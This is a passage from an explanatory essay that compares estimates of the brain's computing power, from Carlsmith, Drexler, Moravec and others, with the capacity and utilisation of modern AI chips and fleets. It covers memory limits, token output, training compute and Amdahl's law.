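| Functional, retina | The whole brain is like 10³ to 10⁶ retinas | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain doesn't beat an ideal computer that runs on 20 watts | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
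| Communication | Brains and computers balance messages and arithmetic alike | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that doing so requires more than 10²¹. These are his personal estimates, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. The gap matters for arguments based on hardware, because one H100 at its 8-bit peak supplies twice the lower figure, while the higher figure would take half a million of them.

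### What a copy would cost

Another way to get a machine to do what a brain does is to copy a brain in software. Its attraction is that nobody would have to understand how the brain solves problems, only how its parts behave. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The answer depends on how detailed the copy has to be, and AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants at the authors' workshop thought most plausible:

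- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, which treats each neuron as a unit that receives and sends spikes;
- 10²² for electrophysiology, which also simulates the electrical behaviour within each cell;
- 10²⁵ for the metabolome, which adds the chemistry of the cells.

At peak rates, the first estimate would take about 500 H100s and the second about 5 million. The third would take 5 billion, about 300 times the world total that Stanford HAI reports for 2026. The roadmap's estimates, which are very rough, go up to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for simulating individual molecules. Carlsmith points out that the first seems inconsistent with the method used for the others. That method would multiply 10¹⁵ components by 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second, giving 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the first estimate.

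Even the lowest of the three is a thousand times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, because a copy has to reproduce the machinery as well as the result. He illustrates this with a V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹. That estimate would be 200,000 times too high, because a single multiplication takes a great many transistors.

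Real emulations have the same problem. One group simulated every transistor of the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran at about a million cycles a second. On a modern computer running at about a billion cycles a second, the simulation ran at only a thousand. A program written to do the chip's calculations directly would have run far faster than the original chip.

Nobody knows how far the comparison with chips applies to brains. If neurons and synapses are like transistors, with many of them needed for each useful step, then 10¹⁵ is too high. If important computation happens inside them, then a model at the level of whole neurons and synapses may not work, however fast it runs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range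 of situations. Simulating 302 neurons takes little computing, so the obstacle was mainly a lack of knowledge.

### How busy a brain is

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but on average they fire far less often. AI Impacts uses a range of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second for the average. If the peak is 100, the brain's utilisation is between 0.1 and 2 per cent, similar to that of a chip generating text for a single user.

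Energy seems to be the main reason neurons fire so rarely on average. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith relies on, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support. He estimated an average of 0.16 per neuron per second in the cortex, or 0.94 if every uncertain figure is chosen to minimise the energy spikes use. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Few neurons can therefore be very active at once. If an active neuron fires 20 times a second and the rest are silent, an average of 0.16 allows fewer than 1 per cent to be active at any moment.

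Recordings can make the average neuron seem more active than it is because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers could overlook them.

An estimate can count what the brain does or what it could do if every neuron fired at full speed. Some older estimates effectively counted the second. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 100 spikes a second per neuron and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Assuming one spike a second and the same number of synapses would have given about 10¹⁵.

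Actual activity is the better measure for comparing a brain with a computer. A data centre can run close to its peak for days if it has suitable work and enough power. Single neurons can fire 100 times a second, but the brain can't sustain that rate across all its neurons, because it would need many times the energy the entire body uses. Someone making a lower-bound argument can still use that rate as a deliberately high figure, as long as they don't present it as the brain's actual activity.

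A neuron that stays silent can help to distinguish one sight or thought from another, unlike a chip waiting for data, which contributes nothing to the answer. Different neurons are also active at different times, so a system that worked in the same way would have to keep the whole network ready even if it used less than 1 per cent of it at once.

### Sparse events on dense chips

The brain's low firing rate makes its computing capacity look small, but also makes that capacity harder to compare with a chip's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need, and that a gaming graphics card comes close to it. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second as a reasonable middle estimate, but disputes that a card with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could process them.

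Chips reach their peak rate when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's network is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a small share of the neurons around it. To run such a network as dense blocks, a programmer has to fill in the missing connections with zeros, which the chip also has to multiply. Cannell estimates that this turns 10¹⁴ synapses into at least 10¹⁵ numbers. Processing them all 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times the number of synaptic events per second.

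Byrnes replies that there is no reason to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. If the brain represents an idea by a particular set of active neurons, a program can represent it by a serial number. A hundred closely linked neurons may do one job that a programmer could write as a single function. Neurons are also too slow for the brain to use methods that take many steps in a row, but a computer can use such methods freely.

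Cannell and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Cannell's figure is the computing needed to run a brain-like network on today's kind of chip, while Byrnes's is a claim about software that nobody has written yet. Carlsmith sides with Byrnes to the extent that he regards multiplying by zero as an engineering problem, and some chip designers are trying to avoid those multiplications. Models like Beam already skip most of their parameters for each token, though this somewhat reduces utilisation. Still, an argument from hardware should allow at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain if it is to withstand Cannell's objection, and this is also the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

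### Memory may run out first

Carlsmith assumes in all his figures that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. He warns that the figures alone aren't enough to judge whether a particular machine could match a person.

Suppose a simulated brain has 10¹⁴ synapses. Each synapse takes up one byte and receives one spike a second, and each spike requires one FLOP. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of main memory.

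| Resource | The simulation needs | One H100 has | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.05 |
| Reading from memory | 10¹⁴ bytes/s | 3.35 × 10¹² bytes/s | 30 |
| Storage | 10¹⁴ bytes | 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 1,250 |

One chip can do twenty times the arithmetic the simulation needs, but storing the synapses would take more than a thousand chips. The example understates the memory needed, because it leaves out the data that record which neurons connect to which.

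Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* reaches a similar result for the GPUs of 2021. One GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needed. A thousand GPUs could hold the network and run about a thousand copies of it at once. Operators gain the same efficiency when they serve many users together. It works only if all the copies share the same synapses, because a thousand different brains would need a thousand times the memory.

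Moving the data also takes a lot of energy. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that reading a brain-sized network's weights from a GPU's memory 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power a brain uses. In the brain, each synapse stores its weight where it is used, so only the spikes have to travel.

As with sparsity, one reply is that a machine needn't copy the brain's design. Byrnes doubts that the brain holds anything like 10¹⁴ bytes of useful information. If he is right, a well-written program could be much smaller. Cannell answers that a compact program usually has to do more computation each time it uses its stored information. Izhikevich used extra computation to save memory when he simulated a brain-sized network. Storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program regenerated all the connections at every step.

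## Could a machine that is mostly idle still outperform people?

On arithmetic alone, it could. A fleet of 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. At 3 per cent utilisation it does 3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, which is 3,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match a person. But estimates of how much computation the brain does vary enormously, and nobody knows how efficient the software would be. Each of these uncertainties usually matters more than how idle the machine is, and on other defensible assumptions the same fleet can't match even one person.

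### The argument as an inequality

The lower-bound argument has four premises:

1. The machine's computing capacity is at least C.
2. Its utilisation is at least u.
3. With the right software, B FLOP/s would be enough to match a person at the tasks in question.
4. The machine has software that can do those tasks, and this software needs at most P times as many operations as B allows.

B is the brain-equivalent budget and P is the software penalty. The machine has enough computing to match one person, at a person's speed, if

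utilisation × capacity ÷ software penalty ≥ brain-equivalent budget

or u × C / P ≥ B. Any surplus can go towards doing the work faster or doing the work of more people.

A penalty of 1 means that the software needs as many operations as the budget assumes, and a penalty of 100 means that it needs a hundred times as many. The penalty can also be less than 1, because the budget is only an estimate of what would be enough. For software that can't do the task at all, the penalty is undefined and extra capacity won't help. Premise 4 therefore assumes that software able to do the task already exists, though that software is the hardest thing to produce.

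Cannell's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a brain-like network already includes the multiplications by zero that ordinary chips perform. Using it as the budget and also adding a penalty for those zeros would count the same waste twice. Carlsmith's budgets don't include the time chips spend waiting for data from memory, so the utilisation should account for that delay.

### Break-even utilisation

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest utilisation at which the machine still delivers one brain-equivalent budget:

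break-even utilisation = P × B / C

The chips in the example are about as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. The H800, a closely related Nvidia chip, has the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an article on running language models efficiently. For 100,000 such chips, the results are:

| Brain-equivalent budget (FLOP/s) | Software penalty | Break-even utilisation | People matched at 3% utilisation |
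|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.001% | 3,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 10²² | 1 | 10,000% (impossible) | 0.0003 |

In the first two rows, the fleet could be idle almost all the time and still have enough computing. In the third, it would have to be used about as fully as a reasonably busy commercial service. In the last, which uses the workshop estimate for copying the electrical behaviour inside each brain cell, it would fall short even at full speed. By Stanford HAI's count, all the AI chips in the world would have to run at about 30 per cent of their 8-bit peak to supply that much computing once.

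Reported utilisation runs from about 0.3 per cent, for a chip generating text for one user, to 55 per cent, for ByteDance's large training run. If the brain budget multiplied by the penalty is below about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the fleet has enough computing capacity at any utilisation in this range. If it is above about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the fleet has too little even at 55 per cent. Utilisation therefore decides the result only between these two thresholds, which differ by a factor of less than 200. Estimates of the brain budget vary more widely, by a factor of 10,000 even within Carlsmith's preferred method and by a factor of a trillion if one includes detailed copies of the brain.

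Capacity is the best known of the four quantities, but it can still matter when the margin is thin. LMSYS gives a 16-bit peak of only 148 trillion operations a second for the H20, a chip that the Chinese company Ant Group runs in very large clusters. If 100,000 H20s replace the faster chips, the break-even in the third row rises from 10 to 68 per cent, which is more than ByteDance achieved.

The answer also depends on how many people the fleet has to match, and the table compares it with only one. In the second row, the fleet would have to run at 100 per cent of its peak to match a thousand people at once.

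### Drexler's comparison

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest argument of this kind. In the last section of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he asks whether a 1 PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) machine could exceed the basic capacity of the human brain. He chose that size because Nvidia had introduced a 0.96 PFLOP/s machine in 2017 for $150,000, a price a laboratory could afford. One H100 now has about the same peak speed.

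Drexler doesn't count synapses or spikes, because he distrusts comparisons between a synapse firing and a computer doing arithmetic. He takes a narrow task that a program already does about as well as a person, and works out two fractions. The machine fraction is the FLOP/s the program needs to work at human speed, divided by 10¹⁵. The brain fraction is the share of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need for the same task. He then divides one by the other:

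R = brain fraction / machine fraction

If a task takes a thousandth of the brain's activity but only a hundred-thousandth of the machine's capacity, R is 100, and the machine has the capacity of about 100 brains.

Drexler's first case is vision. Google's Inception program sorted pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. At ten pictures a second, it needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 10⁻⁵ of the machine's capacity. The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain, and Drexler supposes that this task would take about 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or about 10⁻³ of the brain.

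For speech he uses Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribed English and Mandarin with accuracy close to or better than a person's. He supposes that it does the equivalent of a tenth of the work of the brain areas for hearing and word meaning, which make up at least 1 per cent of the brain. For translation he uses Google's neural system, running at one sentence a second. He guesses that people use up to 1 per cent of their brain activity on the vocabulary, grammar and idiom, not counting broader understanding of the text.

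| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Machine fraction | Brain fraction (guess) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising pictures | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Translating | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 |

Drexler concludes that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably has at least the raw capacity of a human brain, and by his plausible estimates it has 10 or more times as much. He expects that when someone writes software with broad human abilities, the hardware to run it at faster than human speed will already exist, a situation known as a hardware overhang.

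### What happens to R when the machine is idle

The machine fraction is a count of the operations a program needs. It would equal the share of the machine's time only if the machine ran at its peak, so R assumes full utilisation. For a real machine, the conclusion requires

R × utilisation > 1

A machine with R times the capacity of a human brain can still match one brain at 0.1 per cent utilisation if R is 1,000, at 1 per cent if R is 100, and at 10 per cent if R is 10. Nvidia reported 20 per cent utilisation for training jobs on its own clusters. At that level, a machine with an R of 100 has the capacity of 20 brains in use. A chip serving a single user runs at 0.3 per cent utilisation, which would leave the same machine with less than a third of one brain's capacity.

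Drexler calculated his ratios by counting operations, so a program that runs at a fifth of the machine's peak speed takes up five times the share of the machine that he gives it. He argues that the ratios roughly account for limits such as memory speed, because they compare similar programs on similar hardware. That would be right if he had measured how much of the machine's time each program took.

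Idleness also affects Drexler's claim about how fast machines learn. He calculates that a 1 PFLOP/s machine could train the picture and speech programs in hours and the translation program in weeks, while people take months or years to learn to recognise objects or translate a language. He puts the training compute at about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the first two programs and 10²¹ for the third, which would take just under three hours and just under 12 days at full speed. At 1 per cent utilisation, these times become 12 days and more than three years. The machine still learns to recognise pictures faster than a child does, but it no longer has a clear lead in translation.

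His answer to the large amount of computation needed for training is that a developer can train a system on a much larger machine and then copy the result onto any number of smaller ones. We can't copy a person's training like this. His answer works well for language models, which would take centuries to train on one of the smaller machines.

### The guessed fraction

The brain fraction is the weakest step. Drexler acknowledges that nobody can measure it, since no part of the brain does the same task as the program. The early layers of an image-recognition program resemble the early stages of human vision, but the higher levels are less alike, because the program ends with a label while the brain goes on to use the visual information. The human eye also takes in a different field of view, with different detail, and attention affects even the first stages of human visual processing.

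He argues that rough limits are enough. For the early stages of vision, he finds it hard to see how the fraction could be above 0.1 or below 0.001. Those limits would put R between 100 and 10,000, and his worked example uses 100. He considers this cautious, partly because he estimates the fractions from the volume of brain tissue, although the areas a task needs are usually more active than the rest.

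His logic is sound if the lowest plausible brain fraction is above the machine fraction. At full utilisation there is plenty of room, since the vision case would fail only if the task took less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity. But the smallest brain fraction that will do is really

machine fraction / utilisation

At 1 per cent utilisation this is 0.001 for vision, exactly the lower limit that Drexler considered safe. Translation has no margin either, because its brain fraction would have to be at least 0.01, which is the value he guessed. Only speech has a margin, a factor of ten, and it depends on Drexler's guess that the task uses 10 per cent of the relevant cortex. If he had assigned 1 per cent, as he did for vision, there would be no margin.

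These limits are open to dispute. Drexler and Carlsmith agree closely on how much computation the program needs, but they differ on how much of human vision it does. In Carlsmith's calculation from the visual cortex, the middle case allowed a fraction as low as 0.0001, a tenth of Drexler's minimum. Carlsmith also multiplied the program's computation by 100 to allow for how much better people see, which Drexler didn't do. That factor alone lowers Drexler's R for vision from 100 to 1, and using Carlsmith's lower fraction as well reduces it to 0.1.

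The agreement between Drexler's three cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Drexler guessed all three fractions himself, probably with similar instincts about what was reasonable. He also had to choose tasks that programs had already mastered, and those may be the tasks that need the least computing. Carlsmith warns about the same bias in neuroscience, where the success of simple models of some brain circuits proves little about circuits that nobody has managed to model. He gives estimates of this type less weight than his synapse counts, partly because researchers are unsure what the visual cortex is doing. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, which scales up from the visual cortex in much the same way, warns that the method doesn't give sharp bounds.

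In 2023, Drexler wrote that language models had strengthened his conclusion by extending the comparison to more obviously intellectual tasks. He admitted that his method combines many vague comparisons into one number, but still thought the result was robust. He didn't publish a new value of R.

A model with 10¹¹ active parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP/s to write five tokens a second, which is a thousandth of the machine's capacity. If writing a considered answer takes a tenth of a person's brain activity, R is again about 100. However, many recent models write long working notes before they answer. If they write a hundred tokens of notes for every token of the answer, R would fall to about 1.

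A large fleet makes most of these doubts less important. Even with an R of 0.1 and utilisation of 1 per cent, 100,000 machines of Drexler's size would have the capacity of 100 brains. His argument is fragile for the single machine he wrote about but much more secure for a modern data centre. However, Drexler also lists values of R based on other people's estimates, the lowest of which is 10⁻⁷, for simulating the electrical activity inside neurons. At that value, 100,000 machines running at their peak would have a hundredth of the capacity of one brain.

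### The retina as a cross-check

Drexler checks his results against the older retina estimate from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and movement and sends the results to the brain, and robot vision programs could already do something similar.

The steps are set out in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point:

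100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this estimate, matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Drexler treats an instruction as one FLOP, which makes R about 10. He suggests that a working retina is probably more active than an average piece of brain of the same size, and that adjusting for this would raise R above 100.

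Working out what a program must do to match the retina requires less guesswork than doing the same for the cortex, so most of the uncertainty is in the scaling from retina to brain. Moravec scaled by size, but he also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by those counts would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and raise R to 1,000. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier calculation that did use neuron counts and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of the later figure.

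Moravec's estimate that matching the retina takes 10⁹ operations a second is less certain than it seems. The artificial networks that predict the retina's output need at least 10,000 times as many. If we scaled up from their figures instead, R would be somewhere between 0.1 and 10⁻⁵. The estimates differ because Moravec's program only has to find edges and movement, while the networks have to reproduce what the cells do. Moravec says that his figure is for very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons, and that it is probably too low for simulating each neuron. In the inequality, he is assuming a software penalty of 1 and a very small budget.

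### Counting words instead of brains

Another way to test whether an underused machine can outperform people is to look at what it produces. This needs no estimate of the brain. Consider a language model with 10¹¹ active parameters, which needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. On one chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 10 per cent utilisation, it produces

0.1 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 500 tokens per second

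At 1 per cent it produces 50. People speak at a few tokens a second, so even the slower figure is more than ten times as fast. (An H100's memory is too small to hold a model of this size. In practice, the figure would be one chip's share of what a group of chips produces.)

Real services do at least this well. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a replication, on 96 H100s, of the set-up that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to serve its models. It reports an output of 22,300 tokens a second for each group of eight chips, or almost 2,800 per chip. DeepSeek's R1 model uses 37 billion parameters per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*, so generating the output used about 10 per cent of each chip's 8-bit peak. With 100 billion active parameters, the same amount of arithmetic would produce about 1,000 tokens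 a second per chip, twice as many as in the example.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's published figures for one day of its service in February 2025. An average of about 1,800 H800 chips served users that day. They generated 168 billion tokens, or 1.9 million a second, which is roughly what half a million people would produce if they all talked without a pause. They also took in 608 billion input tokens, more than half of which the system had already processed and stored. Counting two operations per active parameter for each of the remaining input and output tokens, the chips used about 10 per cent of their peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity.

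The margin is smaller when each user wants fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that an H100 can handle up to 1,376 tokens a second in total, but only 74 if each user is to receive 50 a second. At 74 tokens a second, the chip uses about 0.3 per cent of its peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity. The count appears to include the text users send, which in this test was about eight tokens for every one they received. If so, each chip wrote only about eight tokens a second, which is still around twice as fast as a person talks. A newer Nvidia chip, the B300, handles 24 times as many tokens a second in total at the same speed per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*.

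These comparisons measure the quantity of text, not its quality or the thought behind it. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, suggested that various human movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits of information per second. A person may think for an hour and write one sentence. Short answers can also take a lot of computation. In Carlsmith's example, finding the prime factors of one number of about 800 bits took some 900 years of processor time. A system that writes quickly may be doing very little computation for each word.

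Comparing work rather than words requires knowing how many tokens a job takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this has been poorly measured. If a job takes a person eight hours and a model 10 million tokens, the chip in the example would finish it in about five and a half hours at 10 per cent utilisation and in 56 hours at 1 per cent. It would match the person's time at about 7 per cent. Here, unlike in most of the brain comparisons, an ordinary difference in utilisation determines whether the person or the chip finishes first. The 500 tokens a second that the chip produces at 10 per cent utilisation are its total output. If it writes only 50 a second for each user, it can finish in five and a half hours only by splitting the job into ten parts and working on them at the same time.

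Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates from token prices and the cost of running chips that an H100 does as much in half an hour as an expert does in an hour, on tasks that models could already do. By that estimate, 100,000 H100s would do the work of 200,000 experts if they were always in use, and of 6,000 if they were in use 3 per cent of the time. These numbers should not be reduced further for low MFU, because the estimate of what a chip does in an hour already accounts for the capacity it loses while running.

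Milkweed uses the estimate to argue that AI is still small. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Fully used, they could at best have supplied the labour of 8 million people, less than 1 per cent of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. Even so, a mostly idle fleet could outproduce a large company at suitable tasks. Both the number of chips and the range of tasks AI can do have grown since, so estimates like this go out of date quickly.

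### Idle on average, busy when it matters

Two fleets with the same average utilisation can behave very differently. For example, two fleets could both average 3 per cent under the conditions in the third row of the break-even table, where the budget is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the penalty is 100 and the break-even is 10 per cent.

In the first fleet, every chip runs all day at 3 per cent of its peak because it is always waiting for memory. The fleet delivers a constant 0.3 of a brain-equivalent budget and never matches a person's speed. In the second, the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak for an hour and 48 minutes and are idle for the rest of the day. While they run, they deliver four budgets. This fleet could take one hour to solve an urgent problem that would take a person four hours, if the software can use all the chips at once.

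Each fleet does the equivalent of 7.2 hours of a person's work in a day, which is close to a normal working day. The daily average is the right figure to put into the inequality when comparing how much work gets done. The right figure for judging whether the machine could beat a person at a particular task is its utilisation during that task, and a low daily average isn't evidence that this utilisation would be low.

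The reason chips are idle matters more than the percentage, because chips with no job can take on an urgent one, while chips waiting for memory will have to wait again if they are given the same kind of work. A monthly average of 3 per cent doesn't distinguish between the two.

Idle chips can't run a large job at full speed immediately, because the operator has to load the model onto them and the job then takes time to speed up. Reflection AI's training run typically needed about 40 minutes after a restart to get close to normal speed. Such a delay hardly matters for a week-long task, but a person could finish a twenty-minute task before the cluster was properly running. A model that is already loaded can start much sooner, which is one reason operators keep some chips idle on purpose.

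A company can also use chips for other work when its users don't need them. Atlas Cloud quotes DeepSeek as saying that it moves chips from its public service to research and training at night, when demand is low. In an emergency it could stop the research, so it could apply more capacity to one task than either its idle chips or the chips in its public service would suggest.

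## What does an argument from capacity leave out?

The lower-bound argument is based on a count of operations and assumes that a working program is available. Anyone who uses it to predict AI progress must also work out how people will find that program, how much computing it takes to train, and which steps of a job have to wait for earlier ones. Forecasters have used hardware trends to predict dates for AI milestones since the 1970s, and their hardware predictions have generally been more accurate than their AI predictions.

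### Finding the program

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) discusses whales and dolphins, which have much bigger cortices than people but no human-level language or abstract thought. This is a problem for the view that size is sufficient. Bostrom suggests that they may lack something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, the program may not be very hard to find, but a big brain without it would still lack these abilities.

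Moravec relied on hardware more than most forecasters, but even he didn't think it was enough. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

The usual reply is that plentiful hardware makes the program easier to find. At 30 per cent of its 10²⁰ FLOP/s peak, the fleet of 100,000 chips performs 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If an efficient program would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the fleet could run one that needs 30,000 times as much computation, so researchers don't have to find the efficient one first. More hardware also lets them try and fail more often. If each training attempt takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the fleet finishes one in about nine hours and could make more than 900 a year. A fleet a thousandth of the size would need over a year for one.

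With the hardware overhang that Drexler expects, the change can be sudden, because the fleet already has enough arithmetic capacity for 30,000 copies of the efficient program when someone writes it. Without an overhang, the first copy would use the machine's full capacity, and its owner would have to wait for new chips to run a second.

In the paper that contains his retina estimate, Moravec argues that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. Bostrom uses the same idea to explain why AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers' computers were stuck at about a million operations a second, which he compares to an insect's brain, and their programs were about as clever as insects. On that view, the failures of those decades are weak evidence of what happens once the hardware is big enough.

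The economist Robin Hanson questioned this argument in a 1998 exchange with Moravec. If the median researcher's computer determines how fast AI progresses, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Few people would expect that to work, because researchers are needed to think of experiments.

Hardware is also little help without a good search method. Evolution found the human brain by trial and error, and one estimate from around 2006 puts the computation done by all the brains along the way at roughly 10⁴³ operations. Colossus 2, at its peak of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, would need about 100 trillion years to do that many. Modern training is practical because people invented a way to work out which direction to adjust each parameter, instead of trying changes at random.

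AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) offers a rough test of how much hardware matters compared with software. It defines human-level hardware as hardware that computes as much as a brain and costs no more than a person. Paying a person $100 an hour, day and night for three years, would cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so hardware at that price must supply 4 × 10⁹ to 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 supplied between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

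Since the two ranges overlap, AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive later. If hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as the hardware. AI Impacts treats the absence of human-level AI as some evidence against that view. This evidence was weak in 2017, when the hardware had probably not arrived. It is a little stronger now, because an H100 bought for $30,000 supplies about 3 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar, well inside the target range.

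### Producing a mind and running one

Carlsmith's figure is the cost of running a finished program. A person also has to learn, and one way to estimate the cost is to count everything the brain computes while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure, about 10²⁴ FLOP, is the lifetime training compute, and developers passed it some time ago. The main training phase of Reflection AI's Beam took about three times as much. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times as much, and Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. GPT-4 and Grok 4 could each state more facts than any one person could, but neither could do everything a competent adult can.

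So with the methods that produced GPT-4, neither 10²⁴ FLOP nor 20 times as much was enough. Other methods might still make 10²⁴ FLOP enough, since GPT-4's developers had only the software of 2023. They also trained it mostly to predict text, whereas a child spends those years moving, handling objects and dealing with people. Some of the shortfall may come from what the models were trained on rather than how much computing they used.

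The brain estimate may be too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4's training used a fifth of that, so its failings would not count against the argument from capacity. Grok 4's training, however, would still have used five times the lifetime total.

Another possibility is that the lifetime figure leaves out most of the work, because a baby's brain starts with a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. Bostrom doubts that this inheritance is very detailed. In one experiment, researchers redirected visual signals to the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If general-purpose tissue can learn such different jobs, the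 genes probably don't specify each one. But some older parts of the brain are less flexible. People who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training cost more carefully in a 2020 report that people usually call *Bio Anchors*. Its main approach estimates how large an artificial network would have to be to match a brain, and how many examples it would have to learn from. The cost also depends on how long each example lasts. A model can find out within a second whether it guessed the next word, but it may need months to find out whether a business plan worked. In simplified form,

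training compute ≈ FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, learning from 10 trillion examples takes 10²⁸ FLOP if each example lasts a second, 3.6 × 10³¹ if it lasts an hour and about 3 × 10³⁵ if it lasts a year. Even the one-second total is 10,000 times the lifetime figure. The learner is much less efficient than a child, and each example may last a long time.

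Training takes so much computation that anyone with enough hardware to train a model can usually run many copies of it. A cluster that trained Grok 4 in three months would have to deliver about 6 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. If each copy of the trained model needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same cluster could run about 60,000 copies, as long as they fitted in memory and used the chips as efficiently as training did. So there may be a hardware overhang as soon as training ends, even if hardware was scarce until then.

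### Steps that can't run side by side

A fleet's spare chips can help only with work that the software can divide. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence in 1967. If a share p of a job can be spread over N chips and the rest has to run in sequence,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Suppose a job would take one chip 100 hours, and 95 per cent of the work can be divided among chips. On 1,000 chips, the divisible part takes under six minutes, but the rest still takes five hours, so the job runs only 19.6 times as fast. No number of chips can make it more than 20 times as fast. Using 3,000 chips from a fleet of 100,000, the job takes five hours and two minutes, and adding the other 97,000 saves less than two minutes.

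Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. People with a bigger machine often choose a bigger job, and the extra work may be easy to split among processors, as when a company screens a million candidate drugs instead of a thousand. But testing the best candidate on patients takes as long as before.

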